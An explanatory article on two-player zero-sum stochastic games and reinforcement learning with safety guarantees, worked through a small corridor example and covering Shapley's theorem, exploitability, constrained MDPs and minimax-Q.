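# Reinforcement learning with safety guarantees in two-player stochastic games

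## Two-player stochastic games and how agents learn in them

A two-player stochastic game is a mathematical model of a step-by-step process whose course depends on both players' choices and on chance. Computer scientists use such games to reason about a system that has to work in an unpredictable and untrusted environment. The first player represents the system, such as a delivery robot or a piece of control software. The second represents whatever might interfere with it, such as other traffic, a faulty component or an attacker. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. An agent can learn to play a stochastic game this way, often very well, but its scores don't establish how well it will do against opponents it has never met. A safety guarantee is a proof, or a bound with a stated chance of error,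 that also covers those opponents.

Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953). *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game. The model reduces to an ordinary one-shot game played repeatedly if the state never changes, and to a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single decision-maker facing chance, if the second player has no choices to make.

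### The model

A game has a finite set of states, and in each state each player has a finite set of actions. When the agent picks action i and the opponent picks action j in state x, P(y | x, i, j) is the probability that play moves to state y, and r(x, i, j) is the reward the agent collects on that step. Both depend only on the current state and actions. An action therefore affects both the immediate reward and the probabilities of the next state, as Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019) point out in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*. These two effects often conflict.

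The games here are zero-sum, so whatever the agent gains, the opponent loses. Few real opponents are that hostile, but the assumption is useful because a result that holds against an opponent trying to make the agent fail also holds against a careless or friendly one.

In a concurrent game, both players choose their moves at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. In a turn-based game, each state belongs to one player, and only that player moves there. Turn-based games are easier, and the next example is turn-based.

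The corridor game has four states. From s, the agent has to reach a goal G without ending in a crash X, and it can take one of two routes. "Long" avoids the opponent and leads to G with probability 0.9 and to X with probability 0.1. "Short" leads to a, the mouth of a corridor, where the opponent moves. If the opponent picks "block", the agent reaches G with probability 0.3, crashes with probability 0.2 and returns to s with probability 0.5. If the opponent picks "wait", the agent reaches G with probability 0.6 and returns to s with probability 0.4. G and X are final. The agent's payoff is 1 for reaching G and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is the probability of reaching G.

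### Strategies and the value

A strategy gives a player's next action, possibly chosen at random, for every history of states and actions so far. In reinforcement learning, a strategy is called a policy. Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026), in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, sort strategies by two properties. A strategy is memoryless (or stationary) if it depends only on the current state, and pure if it never randomises. A positional strategy is both, so it amounts to a list with one action per state.

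In the corridor game, each player has two positional strategies because each owns only one state with a choice. Suppose the agent always takes the short route and the opponent always waits. Let p be the probability of reaching G from s. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise returns the agent to s, so p = 0.6 + 0.4p, which gives p = 1. The agent cannot crash, so it can keep trying until it succeeds. If the opponent always blocks, the equation becomes p = 0.3 + 0.5p, which gives p = 0.6. The other 0.4 is the probability of a crash. The long route gives 0.9 in both cases because the opponent never gets to move.

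| Agent's strategy | Opponent always blocks | Opponent always waits |
|---|---|---|
| Always long | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Always short | 0.6 | 1 |

The value of a game is the best result a player can guarantee against every opponent strategy. The value at s is 0.9, as the table suggests, even though the table omits strategies that use randomness or depend on past visits, such as an agent that tries the corridor twice and then gives up, or an opponent that waits until the third visit. The agent can guarantee 0.9 by going long. To show that the opponent can hold the agent to 0.9, suppose the opponent always blocks, and let w be the most the agent can then get from s. Each time the agent is at s, it can take 0.9 or enter the corridor, which is worth 0.3 + 0.5w. So w is the larger of 0.9 and 0.3 + 0.5w, and the only solution is w = 0.9. The value at a, where the opponent is about to move, is 0.3 + 0.5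 × 0.9 = 0.75.

Positional strategies were enough in this small example, and Asadi and colleagues note that they do as well as any others in turn-based games generally when the aim is to reach a target.

### Why max-min equals min-max

The argument above approached the value from two sides. In max-min, the agent commits to a strategy first, knowing that the opponent will pick the most damaging reply. In min-max, the opponent commits first. Max-min can never exceed min-max, because replying is never worse than committing first. It is less obvious whether the two are equal, and in concurrent games with pure strategies they may not be.

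*A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) gives a small example in which max-min and min-max differ. Player 1 picks T or B while player 2 picks L or R. Player 1 wins 1 at (T, R) and (B, L), and 0 otherwise. If player 1 has to announce an action first, player 2 answers T with L and B with R, so player 1 gets 0. If player 2 has to announce first, player 1 gets 1. With pure strategies, max-min is therefore 0 and min-max is 1.

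Randomising closes the gap. If player 1 plays T with probability p, it wins with probability p against R and 1 − p against L, so it guarantees the smaller of the two, which is largest at p = 1/2. Player 2 can likewise hold player 1 to 1/2 by tossing a coin. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that randomising always closes the gap when each player has finitely many actions. Each mix of player 2's actions produces a list of expected payoffs, one for each action of player 1. Because expected payoffs are linear in the probabilities, the lists that player 2 can produce form a convex set, one without dents or holes. Suppose every list in this set has at least one payoff above some number c. Then the set does not overlap the region of lists whose payoffs are all at or below c, and a flat surface separates the two. The tilt of that surface gives a set of weights on player 1's actions, and by using these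 weights as probabilities, player 1 earns more than c against everything player 2 can do. So for every c, either player 2 can hold player 1 to c or player 1 can guarantee more than c, which means there is no gap.

Turn-based games escape the difficulty without coin-flipping. Only one player moves in each state, so nobody has to guess at a hidden simultaneous choice.

### Shapley's theorem

Von Neumann's result covers a single round. A stochastic game can go on indefinitely, and the stakes of each round depend on all the rounds after it. Shapley's idea was to fold the future into the current round. Suppose the value v(y) of every state y is already known. Then at state x the players face a one-shot game, whose payoff for the action pair (i, j) is the immediate reward plus what the next state is worth. The value of that one-shot game ought to be v(x):

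v(x) = val [ r(x, i, j) + γ Σ P(y | x, i, j) v(y) ]

Here val is the von Neumann value of the one-shot game with the payoffs in the brackets, and the sum runs over all states y. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and a reward one step later counts γ times as much. Shapley proved that every discounted game has a value, that the values of the states are the only solution of these equations, and that both players have optimal memoryless strategies, which are in general randomised. To play optimally, a player solves the one-shot game at the current state and draws an action from their optimal mixed strategy for that game.

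His own version had no discount factor. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game*, he assumed instead that the game has some chance of ending at every step, whatever actions the players choose. This has much the same effect as discounting, which Attia and Oliu-Barton interpret as a fixed chance that the game stops after each round. A future reward is worth less in proportion to the chance that the game ends before the players collect it.

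*Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) retraces the proof, which relies on a fact about one-shot games: if no payoff changes by more than d, the value changes by no more than d. Suppose two guesses at the values of all the states differ by at most d in any state. When each guess is substituted into the right-hand side of Shapley's equation, the payoffs in the brackets differ by at most γd, because the guesses are multiplied by γ. The new values therefore also differ by at most γd. Substitution leaves a solution unchanged, so if there were two different solutions, the largest difference d between them would have to be at most γd, which is impossible because γ is less than 1. The equation therefore has only one solution, and repeated substitution converges to it from any starting guess.

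We must still show that the solution is what the players can guarantee. If rewards never exceed M in size, everything after the first t steps is worth at most γ^t M/(1 − γ). This bound goes to zero as t grows, so a long enough finite game approximates the infinite game as closely as we like. In a finite game, the players can work backwards from the last round. At each stage, player 1 can secure the one-shot value and player 2 can prevent player 1 from getting more. Max-min therefore equals min-max in each round, and so in the whole game.

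Renault's example becomes a stochastic game if (T, L) means "play again" and the other three outcomes end the game. The equation is then v = 1/(2 − γv), with solution v = 1/(1 + √(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.75, the value is 2/3, and player 1 should play T with probability 2/3. With γ = 0.99, the value rises to about 0.91. A higher γ helps player 1 because player 1 loses only time by playing T when player 2 plays L.

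In the corridor game, v(s) is the larger of 0.9 and v(a), and v(a) is the smaller of 0.3 + 0.5v(s) and 0.6 + 0.4v(s). The solution is v(s) = 0.9 and v(a) = 0.75, as before. The game has no discount, and the move from s to a has no chance of ending the game, so Shapley's condition fails for that move. But any two consecutive moves end the game with probability at least one half, so the shrinking argument still works when applied to pairs of moves.

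Concurrent games get harder without discounting or a similar chance of ending. The standard example is the Big Match, which Renault works through. Each round, player 2 picks L or R, and player 1 either continues or stops. If player 1 continues, it gets 1 for that round if player 2 picked R and 0 if L. If player 1 stops, it gets 1 forever if player 2 picked L in that round and 0 forever if R. Player 1's overall payoff is its average per round over a long play, and the game's value is 1/2. Yet no memoryless strategy, meaning one that depends only on the current state, guarantees player 1 more than 0. If player 1 stops with the same positive probability each round, player 2 can always play R, and player 1 will eventually stop and get 0 forever. If player 1 never stops, player 2 can always play L, and player 1 gets 0 every round. David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found in 1968 that player 1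 can get as close to 1/2 as it likes by counting player 2's past moves and stopping more readily the more often player 2 has picked L. So whether memoryless strategies are enough depends on the game and on how its payoffs are combined.

### Reinforcement learning and the fixed environment

Solving Shapley's equations takes a full description of the game, with every transition probability filled in. A reinforcement learning agent starts without one. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, describe the learning as a loop: the agent observes the state, acts, receives a reward and a new state, and adjusts its policy. Its aim is the return, the sum of all its rewards with later ones discounted by γ. Many methods work through Q-values. Q(x, i) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action i in state x and plays well from then on, so an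 agent with correct Q-values only has to pick the action with the highest one. Q-learning, the classic method, starts from arbitrary numbers and corrects them after every step:

Q(x, i) ← Q(x, i) + α [ r + γ max Q(y, k) − Q(x, i) ]

The maximum runs over the actions k available in the next state y. The bracket compares the reward plus the estimated value of the next state with the agent's previous estimate, and the learning rate α sets how far that estimate moves. According to Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the estimates converge to the true Q-values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, rewards are bounded, and the learning rates shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.

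The choice of γ can change which route the agent learns, even though it doesn't change either route's probability of reaching G. Against an opponent who always waits, always-short reaches G with certainty but may need several attempts, and discounting reduces the value of the reward with each extra attempt. If the agent collects its reward of 1 on the step into G, the short route is worth about 0.977 with γ = 0.99 and about 0.892 with γ = 0.95. The long route is worth 0.9 in both cases, so the agent learns to go short with γ = 0.99 and long with γ = 0.95. Asadi and colleagues describe discounting as a soft horizon, whereas the requirement to reach a target sets no time limit.

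The model also assumes that the transition probabilities and rewards stay the same throughout. Maisonhaute and colleagues call this stationarity, and it is what makes past experience evidence about the future. It generally fails when the game has an opponent. Suppose the opponent in the corridor blocks with probability b. From s, the action "short" then leads to G with probability 0.6 − 0.3b, to X with probability 0.2b, and back to s with probability 0.4 + 0.1b. While b is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and the theoretical guarantees of Q-learning hold. When the opponent changes b, the agent's environment changes even though the rules of the game stay the same. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent's return can therefore change while its own policy is fixed, and that the convergence guarantees of single-agent methods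 no longer apply.

The shrinking learning rate then becomes a drawback. Suppose an agent values each route at the average of its past outcomes. This amounts to a learning rate of 1/n on the nth try, which meets the conditions above. The agent has correctly valued long at 0.9, and it has gone short 1,000 times against a waiting opponent, reaching G every time. Now the opponent starts to block, and each new run succeeds with probability 0.6. The old successes keep the average high, so it takes about 333 more runs to fall to 0.9. The agent can expect about 133 crashes before it changes route.

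The opponent may well change its behavior because of what the agent has learned. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that this applies to deployed systems in general, because a policy that exploits regularities in past data gives others a reason to break them. In the corridor example, an opponent that wants to stop the agent has no reason to block the corridor until the agent has learned to go through it. Some learning methods, such as minimax-Q, estimate Shapley's value directly by replacing the maximum in Q-learning with val.

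### Why success in training is not a guarantee

Suppose that an agent trains against an opponent who always waits, with γ = 0.99 and all the conditions for convergence met. It learns to go short, which is correct against this opponent. Its developers then run 10,000 tests against the same opponent and see no crash. They can be 95 per cent confident that the crash rate against this opponent is below 0.03 per cent, and it is in fact zero. Against an opponent who blocks, the same agent crashes in 40 per cent of its runs. More tests against the first opponent would not have helped, because the uncertainty was about which opponent the agent would face rather than about chance.

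The tests also rank the two strategies in the wrong order. Always-long looks riskier because it crashes once in ten runs on the training ground while the other strategy never does, but only always-long secures the game's value.

Adding some variety to the training opponent does not necessarily fix this problem. Against an opponent who blocks with probability b on each visit, always-short reaches G with probability (0.6 − 0.3b)/(0.6 − 0.1b), which stays above 0.9 as long as b is below 2/7. An agent that meets a block on a quarter of its visits crashes in nearly 9 per cent of its training runs, but going short is still its best choice, reaching G with probability about 0.913 compared with 0.9 otherwise. It has seen every transition in the game, and its estimates may all be accurate, but only for an opponent who blocks a quarter of the time.

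Ding raises the same doubt about much larger systems. Many successes in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in games from Go to StarCraft, were judged by results against fixed agents, average human players or experts in a few matches. It is unclear how many of those policies would hold up against an opponent who studied them for weaknesses. For the corridor, we can calculate the exploitability of always-short. The value is 0.9 and the strategy earns 0.6 against its worst opponent, so its exploitability is the difference, 0.3.

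## What a safety guarantee against an opponent states

"Always-long reaches G with probability at least 0.9, whatever the opponent does" is a simple example of a safety guarantee. It has a property (reaching G), a probability (0.9) and a range of opponents (all of them). It holds in one model, the corridor game with its particular transition probabilities. If the agent learned its strategy from data, the guarantee must also account for the chance that the data were misleading, and specify whether it covers training or only the finished strategy.

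### The clauses of a guarantee

In *As Safe As It Gets*, Kuminov and Tennenholtz prove a guarantee for an agent learning in an unknown game. The agent sees the current state and its own payoffs but never the opponent's actions, while the opponent knows the whole game and everything that has happened in it. Let V(T) be the highest average payoff the agent could guarantee over T steps if it knew the game. Their algorithm earns an average of at least (1 − ε)V(T), with probability at least 1 − δ, against any opponent policy, from a certain round onwards. The number of rounds it needs grows polynomially with the size of the game, T, 1/ε and 1/δ.

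The theorem guarantees an average payoff, so it doesn't rule out any particular bad state. The average includes the learning rounds, so the guarantee covers training, but the agent may do badly early on and make up for it later. The model clause is the restrictive one because it requires that actions fully determine the next state, that different opponent actions give the agent different payoffs, and that the agent have a "reset" action that always returns it to the start. Without a reset, an agent that tries an unknown action may trap itself permanently. The theorem does not apply to the corridor game, which has no reset because a crash is final.

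Confidence is different from the probability of success, though the two are easily confused. Suppose an agent doesn't know how dangerous the long route is, tries it 1,000 times and crashes 100 times. It can then be 95 per cent confident that the crash rate is at most about 0.12, so the guarantee is that, with 95 per cent confidence, the long route reaches G with probability at least 0.88. PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees have this two-part form. More data would improve the confidence or the bound but would not change how dangerous the route is.

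The agent has crashed 100 times by the time this guarantee holds. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) reports that most theoretical results concern the final policy. Keeping every intermediate policy safe too usually requires extra assumptions, such as a safe starting policy, or a mechanism such as a shield that blocks dangerous actions.

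Guarantees also differ in how many steps they cover. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates step-wise checks from multi-step ones. A step-wise check tests whether a trained policy ever picks an unsafe action in a given set of situations, without considering what happens afterwards. A multi-step check follows the policy and its environment together over time, which requires a model of the environment and far more computation. In the corridor, a step-wise check that forbids any action leading directly to X would reject "long" and accept "short", because "short" leads only to a. But always-short crashes with probability up to 0.4, compared with 0.1 for always-long.

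### Sure, almost-sure and threshold safety

A safety objective requires the play never to enter a set of bad states, while a reachability objective requires it to enter a target set at least once. As *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* (2012) points out, an agent trying to avoid a set of states faces an opponent trying to reach it.

An agent can achieve either objective with different degrees of certainty. It wins surely if it has a strategy under which every possible play meets the objective, and almost surely if it has a strategy that meets the objective with probability 1. It wins limit-surely if, for every ε above zero, some strategy succeeds with probability greater than 1 − ε. A threshold guarantee requires a strategy that succeeds with at least a fixed probability p. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) gives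 an example with three robots, in which robot 1 must reach its goal with probability at least p "regardless of the strategies of robots 2 and 3".

De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman's *Concurrent Reachability Games* uses two snowball fights to show that the degrees of certainty differ when the aim is to reach a target. In one, a player throws at the left or right window while the opponent stands behind one of them, and they repeat this until a throw hits. If the thrower picks the window by coin toss each time, a throw eventually hits with probability 1. An endless run of misses is still possible, so the thrower wins almost surely but not surely.

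In the other fight, a player hides behind a hill and wants to run home, and the opponent has a single snowball. The player loses by running just as the opponent throws, but can run home safely if the opponent throws while the player is hiding. A player who runs with probability ε in each round gets home with probability at least 1 − ε, because the throw has only an ε chance of coinciding with the run. No strategy guarantees getting home with probability 1, because a player who runs before the opponent has thrown may be hit, and waiting for the throw may last forever.

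For safety objectives, these distinctions disappear. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that an agent that can stay safe limit-surely can also do so surely. We can show this by building a set from the bad states, repeatedly adding every state in which each of the agent's actions has some opponent reply that might lead into the set. In every remaining state, the agent has an action that keeps the play out of the set whatever the opponent does, so it can stay safe for ever. In the added states, an opponent who picks actions at random has some chance of moving the play a step closer to the bad states under any agent strategy. There are finitely many states, so the chance of eventually reaching a bad one is at least some fixed number q above zero. The best guaranteed probability of safety is therefore either exactly 1 or at most 1 − q.

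*Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) extends part of this result to teams whose members cannot coordinate their random choices. For these teams, limit-sure safety is still equivalent to almost-sure safety, and an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a team can achieve it. Deciding whether a team can reach a target limit-surely is NP-complete, so it is among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly.

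The argument for two players depends only on which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. A sure-safety guarantee therefore holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong, as long as the model includes every transition that can occur. A threshold guarantee can fail if the probabilities are wrong. For example, the guarantee of 0.9 is false if the long route really crashes with probability 0.2.

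### Staying safe by doing nothing

In the original corridor game, every play ends in G or X with probability 1, so the probability of avoiding X equals the probability of reaching G. If the agent gets a third action at s, "stay", which keeps it there, it can avoid X without reaching G by always choosing that action.

| Best guaranteed probability | From s | From a |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid X, without "stay" | 0.9 | 0.75 |
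| Avoid X, with "stay" | 1 | 0.8 |
| Reach G, with or without "stay" | 0.9 | 0.75 |

An agent that always stays at s never crashes, so avoiding X now has value 1 at s, and the agent can achieve it surely. From a, the opponent can block and cause a crash with probability 0.2 before the agent gets back to s, so the value there is 0.8. The winning region for sure safety contains s and G but not a. At s, only "stay" is certain to keep the play in that region, because "long" may lead to X and "short" leads to a, so an agent that must be surely safe has to stay at s forever.

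The new action does not increase the agent's chance of reaching G. If the opponent always blocks, deleting from any play the steps on which the agent stayed leaves a play of the original game, possibly unfinished, so the agent still reaches G with probability at most 0.9. It can achieve 0.9 by going long.

The reach-avoid objective, which requires the agent to reach G without first entering X, rules out the do-nothing solution. It also requires the designer to choose how much risk to accept. Suppose an agent tosses a coin at the start, goes long on heads and stays forever on tails. It reaches G with probability 0.45 and crashes with probability 0.05, each half the probability for an agent that always goes long.

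### Guaranteed payoffs and capped costs

Researchers also use "safe" for requirements that need not mention bad states. In game theory, a player's security level, or safety level, is the highest expected payoff the player can guarantee. In a zero-sum game, this is the game's value. Kuminov and Tennenholtz use the term in this sense.

In the corridor, the security level of 0.9 is also the best guaranteed probability of avoiding a crash if the agent can't stay, but only because of how the payoffs are set. If reaching G through the corridor had a payoff of 2 instead of 1, always-short would guarantee at least 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 against every opponent, compared with 0.9 for always-long. An agent that maximizes its guaranteed payoff would then go short and crash in up to 40 per cent of its runs.

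In reinforcement learning, safety most often means a cap on expected cost. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second signal to the reward, a cost c(x, i) for taking action i in state x. The agent maximises its expected reward subject to

E[ Σ γ^t c(x_t, i_t) ] ≤ d

where x_t and i_t are the state and action at step t, and d is the budget.

Training with such constraints requires little more than ordinary training plus an estimate of the expected cost. The usual method gives cost a weight λ and trains the agent on the reward r − λc. The weight rises when the agent's cost is above the budget and falls when the cost is below it, though never below zero. The method needs no model of the environment, because the agent only has to record the costs it incurs. Shields, by contrast, often depend on a model, a predefined safe set or a supervisor, as Kushwaha and colleagues note. Limiting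 an expected total is also sensible when costs simply add up, as with fuel or wear.

The price method may still exceed the budget before it converges. To limit this, Constrained Policy Optimization, a 2017 algorithm, restricts how far each update can move the policy and provides a bound on how far the cost can exceed the budget after an update. The bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and an update limit of 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times the largest change in expected cost that a single choice by the new policy makes in any state. For a crash probability, which cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative only if that change is below about 0.0007.

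### Rare catastrophes and new opponents

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, object that an expected-cost budget permits rare catastrophes. An average budget of 0.1 units of damage per run allows 1,000 units on one run in 10,000 if the other runs cause none.

Several stricter constraints address this problem. If the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the budget limits the probability of failure, but only roughly, because discounting gives later failures less weight. With γ = 0.99, an agent at s that goes long with probability 0.0099 on each step, and otherwise stays, has an expected discounted crash cost of 0.05. Its actual crash probability is 0.1, because it eventually goes long. Another option is to limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost in the worst few per cent of runs.

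McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, go further and require that the agent almost surely never exceeds its budget. The agent then has to choose actions based on its accumulated cost as well as the current state. They show that even approximately optimal policies are NP-hard to compute in general, although efficient approximations exist if the agent may exceed the budget slightly and the costs are not too large.

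Wu and colleagues also object that a policy can keep to its budget against its training opponents and exceed it against a new one, and none of these constraints prevents that. Suppose a crash costs 1, the budget is 0.1 and there is no discounting. The agent that learned to go short against an opponent blocking a quarter of the time crashed in just under 9 per cent of its runs, so this budget would not have changed its strategy. Against an opponent who always blocks, its expected cost is 0.4. If the training opponent always waits, a policy of always going short never crashes in training and satisfies even the anytime constraint.

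When Wu and colleagues tested four-legged robots in a touchdown game against a human, an attacker trained with Constrained Policy Optimization failed in this way and collided with its opponent. One collision is little evidence of how often this would happen, but it shows that the problem also occurs outside toy examples.

### Every opponent, equilibrium and average

A natural approach is to include the opponent in the constrained problem and look for an equilibrium. In a constrained Nash equilibrium, no player can improve its reward by changing only its own strategy while still meeting its constraints. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the algorithms for finding such equilibria in competitive games as "not well-developed", and most work on safe learning with several agents concerns cooperative teams. An equilibrium may not exist without further conditions. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian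 Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives each player in a zero-sum game an expected budget and adds an assumption to ensure that an equilibrium exists.

Even if the players find an equilibrium, it guarantees less than a constraint that holds against every opponent. *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (2023) requires each player's constraint to hold when everyone plays their equilibrium strategy, but it need not hold if another player deviates. If the corridor opponent loses a little reward each time it blocks, and its reward does not otherwise depend on what happens to the agent, it always waits. The agent's best reply is always-short, which then never crashes. These strategies form an equilibrium that satisfies any cap on crashes. If the opponent blocks anyway, through a fault or out of malice, the agent crashes with probability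 up to 0.4. The agent's safety therefore depends on the opponent following its incentive not to block.

Ordinary zero-sum games are an important exception. In these games, an agent's equilibrium strategy also guarantees the game's value against every opponent, because the opponent would benefit from any deviation that hurt the agent. The guarantee covers only what the payoff includes, so if the agent has to avoid crashes, the payoff must count them. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020) treats the two kinds of guarantee separately. Its software solves a zero-sum game at each step for worst-case properties, and looks for the equilibrium with the best joint result for players who might cooperate.

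A guarantee that only holds on average over opponents is weaker still. If 95 per cent of opponents always wait and 5 per cent always block, always-short reaches G with probability 0.98 on average, well above the 0.9 of always-long. But it crashes in 40 per cent of its runs against the blockers, and an attacker can choose to block. A bound that holds against every opponent also holds for any mixture of them, but a bound on the average may fail against the worst opponent. The stronger guarantee leads to worse performance against harmless opponents, as always-long crashes in a tenth of its runs even against an opponent who would have let it through.

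A method can guarantee safety against every opponent but performance against only some. Wu and colleagues define an action as safe only if it keeps the robot in a region where it can remain safe whatever the opponent does. They also prove that, with an ideal safety filter, an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability, but the proof assumes that the opponent also takes only safe actions. An opponent that takes unsafe actions could not make such a robot unsafe, but the theorem does not rule out a loss to that opponent.

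## How much a trained strategy can lose to its worst opponent

A strategy's exploitability is the gap between the most the agent could guarantee and what this particular strategy guarantees. Let u(σ, τ) be the agent's expected payoff when the agent plays strategy σ and the opponent plays τ, and let v be the value of the game. Then

exploitability(σ) = v − min u(σ, τ)

where the minimum runs over every opponent strategy τ. Exploitability is never negative, because no strategy guarantees more than the value, and it is zero only for an optimal strategy. In the corridor game, always-long has an exploitability of 0, and always-short has one of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

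The agent can also randomize, going short with probability q on each visit to s and long otherwise. If the opponent always blocks, the agent reaches G with probability (0.9 − 0.6q)/(1 − 0.5q), which gives an exploitability of 0.15q/(1 − 0.5q). With q = 0.5, the agent has an exploitability of 0.1. Against an opponent who always waits, the same agent reaches G with probability about 0.94 and looks better than always-long.

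### Computing the worst opponent

Once we fix the agent's strategy, its moves become part of the game's chance transitions, and only the opponent still chooses. The game is then a Markov decision process with the opponent as its single player, so we can compute the minimum in the definition even though the opponent has infinitely many strategies. Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, use this reduction for memoryless strategies and note that it extends to strategies with finite memory if the state also records what the agent remembers.

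When the strategy is always-short, the only decision left is the opponent's at a. Let w be the lowest probability of reaching G from s that the opponent can force. Blocking gives 0.3 + 0.5w and waiting gives 0.6 + 0.4w. Blocking gives less for every w between 0 and 1, so the worst opponent always blocks. Then w = 0.3 + 0.5w, which gives the 0.6 we found earlier. Memory and randomness would not help the opponent, as in other turn-based games with a target to reach. Linear programming solves problems of this kind exactly, even with very many states.

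The reduction also lets an opponent learn its best reply. An opponent facing a fixed agent is in a stationary environment, so the convergence guarantees of Q-learning apply. In a game as large as Go, however, no attacker can try every action in every position, and the attacker that training produces may be far from the worst one. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes such attackers as giving an empirical lower bound on exploitability. If an attacker holds the agent to a payoff of u, the exploitability is at least v − u. For example, an attacker that blocks the corridor on half its visits holds always-short to about 0.82. This shows that the exploitability is at least 0.08, though the true figure is 0.3.

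Better attackers raise the lower bound on how much a strategy can lose, but they never give an upper bound. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts two ways to look for weaknesses. ISMCTS-BR combines tree search with deep reinforcement learning to learn a best reply to a given agent. MADRID, the thesis's own method, trains no attacker and searches for situations that the agent handles badly. If either method finds nothing, a weakness may still exist.

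### Minimax-Q and the soccer challengers

Instead of measuring exploitability after training, an agent can aim for the game's value from the start. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), introduced minimax-Q for this purpose. Ordinary Q-learning keeps one estimate per state and action, which averages over whatever the opponent happened to do. Minimax-Q keeps a separate estimate for each action j of the opponent:

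Q(x, i, j) ← (1 − α) Q(x, i, j) + α [ r + γ V(y) ]

V(x) = max over π of min over j of Σ π(i) Q(x, i, j)

Here π is a set of probabilities for the agent's actions in state x, and the sum runs over those actions. V(x) is the von Neumann value of the one-shot game whose payoffs are the current estimates. Solving a linear program gives both V(x) and the probabilities the agent should use. In a turn-based game, taking a maximum or minimum is enough to find V(x).

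Littman tested minimax-Q on a small soccer game. Two players move simultaneously on a four-by-five grid, and a player who walks into the other loses the ball. An attacker who always makes the same move in a given position can be blocked indefinitely, so good play requires randomness. Using minimax-Q and Q-learning in turn, Littman trained one agent against an opponent that moved at random and another against a learner of its own kind, each for a million steps. Littman then froze each of the four agents and used Q-learning to train a challenger to beat it.

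| Agent's wins, in per cent of completed games | Random opponent | Hand-built opponent | Its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random play | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, trained against random play | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0 |
| Q-learning, trained against Q-learning | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0 |

The agent with the best results in both ordinary tests won no games against its challenger. Littman found that it had learned, by luck, a defence that was perfect against the hand-built opponent. The minimax-Q agents did far better against their challengers but still won less than the 50 per cent that an optimal player could guarantee in this symmetric game. They had not converged after a million steps, and a stronger challenger might have beaten them more often.

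Littman had no proof of convergence in 1994, but he recounts in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019) that work with Csaba Szepesvári later supplied one. He also writes that the experiment's design has a weakness, because an uncooperative training opponent may keep the agent away from much of the game, and the agent may then play very badly in those parts.

This can happen in the corridor game if a minimax-Q agent trains with γ = 0.99 against an opponent who always waits. The agent never sees a block, so its estimate for "block" keeps its initial value. Littman's algorithm starts every estimate at 1, which makes blocking look harmless. The minimum at a then comes from "wait", and the agent learns to go short, just as an ordinary Q-learner would. If the estimates had started at 0, the agent would have gone long, but only because of an arbitrary starting value.

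### Guarantees against a list of opponents

Large games make this problem unavoidable, because training has to stop before the agent has seen every state. In *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning*, Anderson, Darken and Hespanha (2025) work out how reliable the resulting estimates are for zero-sum turn-based games. Their update resembles ordinary Q-learning, except that it subtracts the value of the next state if it is the other player's turn in that state.

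With a single player, stopping training early does limited harm. If the estimates are consistent on a set of explored states and the learned policy never leaves that set, the estimates correctly predict what the policy earns, even if a better policy exists elsewhere. In a two-player game, the opponent can steer play into unexplored states, where the estimates are unreliable. The learned policy may then earn much less than predicted.

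Anderson and colleagues recover a limited guarantee by choosing a list of opponent policies in advance. Training games pair the current policy with each policy on the list and with its own best-looking replies. Training stops only when these games reach no new states and the estimates no longer change. The learned policy is then guaranteed at least the final estimated payoff against every policy on the list.

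They tested this on Atlatl, a war game on a hexagonal grid, in a scenario with about a billion states and a list of 16 expert-written opponents. Without the special exploration, the red side's policy earned less than its estimate against some of the 16. With it, training met the stopping condition after about 500,000 simulated games, and both sides earned at least their estimates against all 16. The protected policies tended to be more cautious. An opponent outside the list could still lead the game into states that training never visited.

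### Training against a learned adversary

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning replaces the fixed list with an opponent that learns. The agent, or protagonist, trains in a zero-sum game against an adversary that disturbs its actions, its observations or the physics of the environment. The aim is usually to produce a robot controller that still works when reality differs from the simulator. At an equilibrium of this game, the protagonist would have zero exploitability against the kinds of disturbance included in the model.

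Training may not reach an equilibrium. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, cite earlier findings that robust adversarial reinforcement learning can be unstable even with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, one of the simplest settings in continuous control. With neural networks, both learners can settle on strategies that neither can improve with a small change, even though a larger change would help.

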